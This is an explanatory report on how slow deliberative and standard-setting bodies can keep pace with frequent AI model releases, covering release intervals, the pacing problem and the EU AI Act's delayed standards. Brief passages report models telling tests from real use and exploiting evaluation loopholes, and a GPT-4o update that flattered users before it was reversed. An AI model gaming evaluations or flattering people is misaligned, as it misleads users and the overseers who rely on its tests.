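# Matching slow legitimate deliberation to fast AI model releases

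## What is the timing mismatch, and when does it matter?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release new models every few weeks, while the public bodies that might decide how those models should behave take months or years to reach a conclusion. These bodies include technical standards committees, government agencies that write binding rules, and citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen from the population by lottery. Their decisions can arrive after the models they concern have gone out of use. But people have less reason to accept a rule that was rushed through without debate.

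The *International AI Safety Report* is a small example of a publishing schedule that proved too slow for AI development. Governments started the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, to give policymakers a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Its team planned one edition a year and published the first in January 2025. Nine months later, on 15 October, the team released an extra "Key Update". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. The announcement, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), promised shorter reports on critical developments.

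In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An official still relying on the first edition in autumn 2025 would have had outdated information on both.

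The steps that make the report slow also give governments more reason to trust it. Over 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. Outside specialists review the early drafts, and then the panel, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups review a later one.

The same trade-off is sharper for bodies that make decisions than for the safety report, which makes no policy recommendations. Deliberation means reaching a collective decision through an informed exchange of reasons among people who represent those affected. Its purpose is to give the decision legitimacy, which means that people have reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. Legitimacy depends on participation (who took part), process (how they decided) and results (what came out). A parent who wants chatbots kept out of schools might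 accept a decision to allow them if parents sat on the body that made it, the body heard the evidence against allowing them, and the rule then worked tolerably well. The parent would have less reason to accept the decision if any of these conditions were missing.

A release is a developer's publication of a new model, or of a new version of an old one, under its own name or number. An unannounced update changes a deployed model's behaviour without a new name or public notice. This makes deliberation harder because the model may no longer behave as it did when the members tried it. A model specification is a developer's published statement of how it intends its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

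### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

This mismatch is an instance of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it as technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. His example is nanotechnology. About fifteen years earlier, he had sat in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern it, but in 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to the field.

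The example shows that legislatures can be very slow, but not whether the lack of a nanotechnology statute harmed anyone. Marchant proposes "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court directly enforces. Soft law is faster, but its legitimacy can still be questioned. He and a colleague compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Programmes were more effective when they had credible indirect enforcement and were perceived as legitimate.

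Governments also face a knowledge problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still intervene, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in an interview that by then the technology is path-dependent and its makers have "a bunch of lobbyists" (Hendrix, 2025, *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*).

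The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different remedies, though people often confuse them. A parliament that could pass a statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what to put in the statute.

AI presents both difficulties at once, in what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The evidence is slow to emerge partly because models can distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before, and partly because leading companies hold internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can study.

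In Collingridge's version of the problem, people who wait at least learn more. That holds when the product stays much the same while the evidence builds up. With AI, a finding about one model may not apply to its successor, so people learn less by waiting than they used to. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI capabilities, which improve significantly from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is a rule that bases a developer's duties on the computing power used in training. Such a rule becomes less effective when developers get better results by using more computing power on each answer.

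### Why a slow response need not mean a widening gap

Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026) claim in *The Moral Check* that institutions must be falling further behind with every release. They contrast exponential growth in AI capability with the "linear" processes of oversight, and write that by the time anyone formally identifies a bias or a failure, the underlying models have gone through several generations.

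The inference does not go through as it stands, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show why with very little mathematics. They write the gap between capability and control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what a deployed AI system can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The gap widens over a period only if C_AI grows by more than C_control does. Being slow is a different condition:

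τ_capability < τ_response.

Here τ_capability is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ_response is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. This inequality does not measure how much each response achieves.

Whether institutions fall behind depends on how long each response takes, how much of the change it covers, and how many responses can run at once. For illustration, suppose that capability rises by one unit every two months and that the authorities take twelve months to answer each rise fully. If they start work on each rise as it comes, a gap of six units opens during the first year. It then stays at six, even though each response takes six times as long as the interval between rises, because one unit of control arrives for every new unit of capability. If the authorities can handle only one rise at a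 time, they answer one unit a year while six arrive, and the gap grows by five units a year. If they instead answer every rise within a month but cover only half of it, the gap grows by three units a year.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that a slow response may do no harm if existing restrictions already cover the change, or if the developer holds back deployment until an adequate response is ready. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so G is a way to organise questions, not a measurement. A steady gap is not necessarily safe either. The six units in the example could be harmless or disastrous, and the calculation doesn't show which. In their view, lag becomes worrying when developers repeatedly deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain the effects. Whether that happens has to be established case by case.

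### Durable and perishable questions

That argument depends heavily on which releases count as "consequential". A release can matter a great deal to programmers and not at all to a panel discussing, say, whether a court may use AI to draft judgments in a language the judge cannot read. The relevant interval is the time until a release changes the question that a given body is trying to answer. Releases overtake a deliberation only if that happens before the deliberation ends. A year-long process may be unaffected by ten releases but ruined by a single unannounced update.

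A question can change in two ways. Its terms may no longer cover what people care about, as when a rule is based on the computing power used in training and developers shift computing outside training. Or the facts that would have settled the question may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

Whether a chatbot may pass as a person is a durable question. The answer depends on what people are entitled to know about whoever is talking to them, and on what follows when they are deceived. A better model makes the disguise more convincing, which raises the stakes, but the arguments a citizens' assembly heard at the start of a year would still hold at the end, so it could spend that year deliberating and lose only time.

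An answer to the question of which test score should trigger extra safeguards can quickly go out of date. In the company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, xAI bases its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and the smaller developer Magic also uses quantitative benchmark thresholds. A score is meaningful only for a particular test and the models that take it. If the next generation of models learns to recognise the test, or if the questions were in its training data, the score that a panel chose after a year of argument no longer measures what the panel wanted to measure.

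Behind a question whose answer new models soon make outdated, there is usually one that stays relevant for longer. For example, the same table in Anthropic's framework describes one of its levels as a substantially increased risk of catastrophic misuse. People can deliberate at length about how much added risk of that kind a society should tolerate, while whoever is working with the current models should decide which score on which test indicates it. Much of the apparent conflict between slow deliberation and fast releases comes from asking the same body to answer both questions as if they were one.

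A question's durability has limits, and they can be hard to see in advance. Under an old rule, whoever owned land also owned the air above it, up to the heavens. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003) notes that this would have seemed natural while only the landowner had any use for that air. But in 1815, after the invention of balloons, an English court refused to treat a board overhanging a garden as a trespass, because the same reasoning would make a balloonist liable to the occupier of every field he crossed. The meaning of "motherhood" was also settled until surrogacy and in vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to bear a child from another woman's egg. A question is therefore durable only relative to the length of the deliberation, and calling it durable is a forecast that can be wrong.

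### Objections to the pacing framing

Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that law and technology are in a race. She writes that people who complain that law fails to keep up rarely define what keeping up would mean, and that most new technology leaves the law nothing to catch up with because all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and drivers of the latest Holden car still have to obey the ordinary rules of the road. In a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she objects that the race metaphor treats law and technology as two things, each at a measurable stage of progress. She replaces the metaphor with four kinds of misfit. The examples below come from her two articles.

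- A new activity may need a law of its own. Railways in the 1800s endangered their workers and the towns along the line.
- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was like accepting by telephone, where acceptance takes effect on receipt, or like accepting by post, where a different rule held. It chose the telephone.
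- A rule may cover too much or too little. Australia's parliament added computer programs to the copyright definition of a "literary work" in 1984.
- A rule may rest on a premise that has ceased to be true, as with ownership up to the heavens.

This is the most useful of the objections because it replaces a vague worry with something a lawyer can look for. It also fits the test above rather well. A court had to produce the telex ruling, but faster telex machines did not reopen it. Most misfits on her list need one good answer, and that answer can come slowly. The pacing problem is then limited to the smaller class of misfits that successive releases keep creating.

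Some apparent pacing failures are really drafting failures. Calo described one to Hendrix. In the early 2010s Google asked Nevada for a law on driverless cars, and the state wrote one around Google's car, defining the technology as a computer doing what a driver would do. Makers of luxury cars then noticed that adaptive cruise control and self-parking met the definition, so their cars would need special licence plates and a $10 million bond. Nevada repealed the law within a year and started over. By Calo's account, the mistake was to treat Google's car as if it represented the whole technology, and a faster legislature would have made the same mistake.

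Other sceptics argue that general law can already handle new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the common law, the rules judges develop from case to case, and warns that special statutes for each invention are brittle and entrench incumbents. An essay in Lawfare accepts the pacing problem and treats it as a reason for restraint, because legislators cannot predict the future and "doing nothing may be the best option of all". A writer in The Dispatch counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, and borrows an argument from finance that a regulator who waits keeps the valuable option of acting later with better information. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* likewise treats it as normal for rules to follow innovation, and reserves the term "pacing problem" for an inordinate and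 unreasonable lag.

The argument for waiting has the weakness that Collingridge identified. Keeping an option open is useful only while it can still be exercised, and entrenchment takes it away. The argument's strength also depends on the question. Waiting to set a test score may do little harm to the quality of regulation, because the score would have become outdated anyway, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. Waiting to decide whether chatbots may pose as people yields hardly any new information, and it lets businesses that depend on the answer grow.

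Scholars disagree about how far general law reaches. Bengio and colleagues note that tort, criminal and contract law apply to AI companies, but it remains uncertain whether liability rules can work when harm is difficult to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, goes further and argues that AI increasingly exceeds the capacity of even the most rigorous legal and political regimes. If he is right, quicker procedures will not help. Bennett Moses, who is sympathetic to the courts, concedes that the common law is slow and piecemeal. Laws that do apply must also be enforced. Stanford CIS (2026) uses the term "pacing problem" for the limited capacity of enforcement bodies to handle all the civil and criminal matters that AI gives rise to, and better deliberation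 would not fix that shortage.

The last objection is that "law cannot keep up" works as an excuse. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, complains that the idea has gone unchecked for decades, despite social and historical research showing how far technology is a product of culture. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, replies that "Law can keep up", because law is itself a social technology for regulating how people behave as their tools change. Fairfield (2021), in *Technology Law*, connects the opposite view with "Silicon Valley barons". Opponents of regulation have taken up the idea, which gives the suspicion some support. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the pacing problem "the great equalizer" in debates over governing technology, since it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. But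 Amin and colleagues start from the same premise and conclude that developers should face compulsory checks before every release, so the premise cannot settle whether to regulate.

Calo's version of the complaint is the hardest to dismiss. He told Hendrix that technology appears inevitable when it is contingent. Talk of pacing usually takes the release schedule as given and asks how institutions might adapt to it. But companies set that schedule under competitive pressure, and Sienicki and Sienicki are right to list postponed deployment among the possible responses. Competition puts any developer that postpones alone at a disadvantage, which is a reason to expect little voluntary postponement, but the law could still regulate release dates.

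## How fast do models change, and how long do deliberative bodies take?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a leading model about every 19 days. Citizens' assemblies, standards committees and rulemaking agencies usually take six months to five years to reach a decision and put it into effect. Dividing the length of a process by the release interval gives the number of releases during it. Both the length and the interval depend on what one counts, and the division can mislead.

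### Counting releases

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list eight flagship launches between 1 January and 22 September 2026, if "flagship" means the company's larger and more capable models. These were Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. By a similar standard, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists six launches in the same period: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which count as one launch because they came out on the same day. Together, the two companies made 14 flagship launches in 265 days, an average of one every 19 days.

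*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the same totals of eight and six. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's notices. These three releases bring the total to 17 launches in 321 days, still one every 19 days.

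Launches were often bunched together, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched flagship models on 5 February and 22 September, but neither launched one between 24 July and 1 September.

Published figures differ mainly because people count different models and different developers. Anthropic also sells mid-sized and small models (Sonnet and Haiku), and OpenAI has "mini" models, chat models and further coding models. Including these brings the total to 26 launches by 17 November, or one every 12 days. 新智元 gets its headline figure of a new flagship every six days by adding at least 28 models from ten Chinese developers.

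*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a blog analysis that states its method, counts 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025, and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes much of the fall to more companies entering the race. The gap between one company's releases is far longer, but it has also shortened. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

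| Developers | What counts | Period in 2026 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone (Segreto) | Flagships | To mid-July | 35 days |
| Anthropic alone (Segreto) | Flagships | To mid-July | 29 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Flagships | To 17 November | 19 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Smaller, chat and coding models too | To 17 November | 12 days |
| Seven companies (Segreto) | Flagships | First half | 8 days |
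| OpenAI, Anthropic and ten Chinese developers (新智元) | Flagships | To 22 September | 6 days |

Even deciding which models are "flagships" takes some judgement. Segreto writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since April 2025, but the research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Muse Spark scored about six points below the best model of the time on Epoch's capability index, so whether it counts depends on how close to the best model it has to be.

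Which row of the table applies depends on who is deliberating. A panel advising one developer on its model specification faces a new flagship model about once a month, while a regulator responsible for the whole market faces one about every week.

Some people expect the interval between releases to shrink much further. 新智元 quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, as forecasting one new model a day by early 2027. Segreto's extrapolation puts that rate around 2029 or 2030, but he distrusts it. Companies sped up partly by replacing rare, large releases with frequent small ones, and they can make that change only once.

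### How far capability moves, and how fast users follow

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much models have changed better than a count of releases does, because a count gives a small revision the same weight as a large advance. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the models that set a new high on release. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models trained to work through a problem before answering), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models.

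At 14 points a year, the best score rises about 7 points during a 180-day assembly, roughly the gap between GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Over 30 months it would rise 35 points, about the gap between the original GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

Most releases do not raise the top score. Of the 58 models in Epoch's table released between 1 January and 13 August 2026, four set a new high. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new high came about every 53 days. Some were barely higher than the last. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and the previous leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, each with a margin of error of about ±3 points.

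A general index can also hide a sudden jump on one kind of task. ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles, came out in March 2026. 新智元 reports that the leading model at the time scored 0.37%, while people scored 100%. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, and 99.9% with additional software around the model. If a panel had started work in March on a safety threshold based on that test, the scores would no longer have distinguished between models by the time it reported.

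New releases matter more if people switch to them quickly, and by one measure they do. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a cloud company that routes software developers' requests to many models. Vercel put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks and found that most traffic went to models less than two months old. If that half-life means a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about 5% would remain after 180 days.

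Vercel is a vendor reporting on its own customers, and it benefits when they value easy switching. These customers are developers who can often change models by editing one line of code. A hospital that has to retest its software would presumably move more slowly. Share of traffic is also an imperfect measure of abandonment. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that the new Kimi K3 model carried nearly two-thirds of traffic to the Kimi family within two weeks of release, but most of that traffic was new, and the older Kimi models lost only a little of theirs.

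People who use ChatGPT can't keep using an old model once OpenAI withdraws it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, and moved existing conversations to newer models. GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT for 174 days, so an assembly whose members tried it there in its launch week and then met over 180 days would have finished after OpenAI removed it. Developers who connect to the models directly can use them for longer. OpenAI left GPT-5.5 available to them, and Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.1 running for exactly a year.

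### Changes under the same name: GPT-4o in April 2025

These counts all miss changes that a developer makes to a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record at least six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, when it was the standard model in ChatGPT. In the first notice, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the model's responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

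On 25 April 2025 OpenAI announced another update to GPT-4o. The company said the model now made better use of saved memories and was better at solving problems in science and mathematics, and that "subtle changes" made it more proactive in guiding conversations. Users soon noticed that it was praising poor ideas and agreeing with almost anything they wrote, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. On 29 April OpenAI announced that it had reversed the update because of the sycophancy.

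In a review published that May, OpenAI said that automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

OpenAI had published a notice of this update, but nobody could have learned from it that the model would flatter people. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so the episode does not appear in a list of releases. It was over in four days, and an assembly could not have agreed a date for its next meeting in that time.

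A clearer case of an unannounced update came in January 2026. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings, it also shortened it on a third by mistake, and so without announcing it. The company restored the third setting 25 days later.

The same model name can also cover different behaviour on the same day. According to Releasebot's copy of the notices, on 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged for Plus and Pro subscribers. Two panel members who tried "GPT-6" at home that evening could have come back with different but accurate impressions.

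### How long deliberation takes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed nearly 300 deliberative processes in 2020. A full citizens' assembly had about 90 members on average and met for about 19 days over 47 weeks. A smaller version, the citizens' jury, had about 34 members and met for about four days over five weeks. Members of a full assembly therefore meet on only about one day in seventeen. They need the time between sessions for their jobs and families, and organisers need it to find witnesses and prepare material.

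Those 47 weeks cover only the time from the first meeting to the last. Ireland's assembly on abortion also took time to set up and to act on. Parliament approved the assembly in July 2016, and its 99 randomly chosen members and their chair first met that October. They spent five weekends on abortion, voted in April 2017 and delivered a report in June. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and voters approved a change to the constitution in May 2018. Abortion services began on 1 January 2019, about 30 months after parliament approved the assembly. The members' meetings spanned about six of those months.

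France's Citizens' Convention for Climate took about as long overall. President Macron announced it in April 2019, and 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020, with interruptions from strikes and the pandemic. Macron replied eight days after the final session and accepted nearly all of the 149 proposals. The resulting climate law took another 14 months, and by then many members had complained that the government had weakened their proposals. A quick government reply is therefore weak evidence of when, or whether, recommendations will take effect.

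International standards take longer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) puts the usual time at about three years. Its AI risk management standard, written jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), took four to five years, according to Chris Meserole, whose remarks appear in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, and he thought this far too long. His members have an interest in quicker standards, but the dates bear him out: the responsible committee first met in April 2018 and the standard appeared in February 2023. (The committees writing standards for the EU's AI Act have also run late.)

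Voting takes up little of that time. National members usually have 12 weeks to vote on whether to start a project, 12 to vote and comment on the full draft, and 8 to vote on the final text. These periods total 32 weeks, about a seventh of the time the AI risk standard took. Most of the rest goes on writing drafts, collecting comments and resolving objections, which experts largely do alongside their ordinary jobs.

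US federal rulemaking is also slow. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and then publishes a final rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. That is a small sample, but the office's later study of 58 workplace safety standards found an average of more than seven years.

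The periods fixed by law and executive order add up to 300 days, about a fifth of the four-year average. For a major rule, the White House may take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public usually has 60 days to comment, the White House may take another 90 days to review the final text, and the rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication. Agencies spend most of the remaining time on research, economic analysis, internal clearance and answering comments.

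| Process | Preparation | Deliberation | Approval | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion | 3 months | 6 months of meetings, 2 more for the report | 11 months to the referendum | 7 months |
| French climate convention | 5 months | 9 months | 8 days to the president's reply, 14 months to the law | Varies by measure |
| ISO/IEC standard | 12-week vote on starting | Drafting and comment, usually two years or more | 12-week and 8-week votes | Whenever users adopt it |
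| Major US rule | Research and drafting, often years, plus up to 90 days' review | Usually 60 days of comment, then months of replies | Up to 90 days' review | At least 60 days |

In both assemblies, more than half the time passed after the members had finished. A standing assembly with its own staff would save some of the preparation time, but the largest delays came later, from parliaments, ministries and voters. Those later steps also added some legitimacy. The Irish referendum took 11 months, but it gave opponents of the change a better reason to accept it than the votes of 99 assembly members could have.

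### The ratio, and what it leaves out

The number of releases during a process is

N = T / Δ,

where T is the length of the process and Δ is the release interval. A 180-day assembly at an interval of 19 days spans about nine releases. With 新智元's six-day interval it spans nearly 30, and with OpenAI's releases alone, on Segreto's figure, about five.

The next table applies the calculation to the processes above, using the 19-day interval between flagship releases and the 53-day interval between new highs on Epoch's index, and rounds down. Most of these processes ran before 2023, so the figures are the number of releases and new highs each would span at the recent pace.

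| Process | Length | Flagship releases | New capability highs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short assembly | 180 days | 9 | 3 |
| Average assembly, first to last meeting (OECD) | 47 weeks | 17 | 6 |
| Irish assembly, approval to first services | 30 months | 47 | 17 |
| Average US rule in the 2009 sample | 4 years | 76 | 27 |
| ISO/IEC AI risk standard | 4.5 years | 86 | 31 |

Taken at face value, this looks hopeless. But N counts every release, including those that leave the body's question unchanged. If q is the share of releases that do change it, the expected number of disruptive releases is q × N. If releases also have independent effects, the chance that the question survives the whole process is

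(1 − q)^N.

Suppose that one flagship release in twenty would change the question. A 180-day assembly, which spans nine releases, then has a 63% chance of finishing before its question changes. The average US rule, which spans 76, has about a 2% chance. If only one release in two hundred would change the question, the chances rise to 96% for the assembly and 68% for the rule. The probability that a release changes the question has to be estimated for each question, and releases don't have independent effects, since competitors tend to reach similar capabilities at about the same time. Still, the calculation shows that the number of releases alone greatly exaggerates the trouble facing a short process on a durable question, and that a question can last long enough for an assembly but not for a four-year rule.

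The GPT-4o episode shows how far q can vary within one subject. The answer to "Does GPT-4o flatter people too much?" was different on 24, 27 and 30 April 2025. The broader question of how far a chatbot should go in telling people what they want to hear was still open 18 months later, when OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 to reduce flattery. An assembly that took up the broader question in May 2025 could have worked on it for a year, while every flagship from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came out, and still reported in time to be useful.

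The AI risk standard is a similar case. Its committee did nearly all the work before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the standard describes how an organisation should identify, assess and treat risks from AI, and very little of that depends on which model the organisation uses. Counting model releases would therefore overstate how outdated the text was when it was published. A standard that listed the tests a language model must pass would have needed rewriting within months.

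The ratio can also understate how much models change, because N counts only named releases and misses updates like the one to GPT-4o. A body that relies on evidence about how a particular model behaves therefore needs to know the name, exact version and date of the model its witnesses tested.

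## What happened when the EU's AI rules had to wait for technical standards?

The main duties in the European Union's AI law were due to start before the technical standards explaining how to meet them were ready. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first came out in October 2026. By then lawmakers had delayed some of the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and the others from August 2027 to August 2028.

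### Why the AI Act relies on standards

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores loan applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for how accurate, say, a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs must be.

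The vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985, EU legislators have confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Companies can prove compliance in another way, but Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, points out that this is more complex and expensive.

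The standards matter even more to some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this for products containing high-risk AI only if the company has also applied standards, or an official substitute, covering all the Act's requirements for the system. If neither exists, the company has to pay for an outside assessor.

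Writing the detail also involves political choices. A standard on bias, for example, may have to settle how much more often a recruitment tool can wrongly reject women than men. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* said the Commission's request would require the standards bodies to make broad discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical choices. The EU had therefore given one committee both a lasting question (how much unequal treatment is tolerable) and one whose answer would soon go out of date (which test detects it in current systems).

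### How a committee makes a harmonised standard

The two bodies that received the request, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. A harmonised standard normally goes through these stages:

1. The Commission sends a formal request, and the standards bodies accept it.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft in a working group and try to reach consensus. Commission officials attend, but they have no vote and do not draft.
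3. The draft goes to public enquiry, usually for 12 weeks. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote on the draft.
4. The working group deals with the comments and revises the text.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text, usually over eight weeks. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the law and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

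The presumption of conformity begins only with the citation. Even after that, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described the checklist it uses at the last stage. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others must be able to reproduce its tests. Its requirements should apply to the product, not to the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

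### Forty-one months to the first standard

The Commission first gave the committee 23 months, although an international standard usually takes three years. The committee also had to start work from a proposal, because the AI Act did not become law until 2024. In June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, the Commission amended its request to match the final Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing on the timetable, *AI Act* (2025), the new deadline was August 2025, only two months later. The committee missed both deadlines.

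The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. CEN and CENELEC published it in October 2026, 41 months after the original request. That was slower than the Commission's timetable but only five months longer than the usual three years. The standard gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, and the European Parliament's briefing, updated on 21 October, mentions its publication but no citation.

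The rest were still in development. A July update by Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), shows how far apart they were:

| Subject of the standard | Stage on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved in the formal vote, awaiting publication |
| Computer vision | Enquiry over, committee working through comments before another vote |
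| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging, taxonomy | In public enquiry, closing between 16 July and 20 August |
| Bias, data quality and governance | With the Commission, public enquiry expected in September |

The standards on bias and data quality, which bear most directly on discrimination, were among the furthest behind.

Leon Smith, writing before the postponement, attributed the delay partly to the standards bodies' limited resources and tight timetable. Smith also wrote that consensus took time because JTC 21 was one of the largest and most varied European standards committees in memory, and that in some areas the Commission was asking it to standardise practices nobody had yet established.

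The drafts also had problems of substance. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. The European Commission reported that the officials found faults in the technical requirements' level of detail, in how the standards fitted together, and in the standards' structure and scope.

Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker than writing a new one. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, but rejected it because its overall aim and its concept of risk differ from the AI Act's. A management standard of this kind largely covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a bank could manage the first kind of risk very well and still refuse loans unfairly.

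None of these causes has much to do with how often developers release models. Leon Smith's list of earlier delays supports this. Radio equipment makers had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for outside assessment. The revision of a cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, even though cement changes less than AI does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, has had similar trouble. In July 2026 the Commission proposed moving that year's deadlines for drafting standards back by two months, according to an independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

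The AI Act's standards were late mainly because legislators set a date that the standards system was unlikely to meet. New models probably contributed by making good practice harder to define. But a quality management standard, like the earlier ISO/IEC standard on AI risk, depends little on which model a company uses.

### The October 2025 shortcut

After both deadlines had passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at having the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC described two changes to the usual process.

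A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the text, would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

The boards also allowed a standard to go to publication without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive. In that case the committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published.

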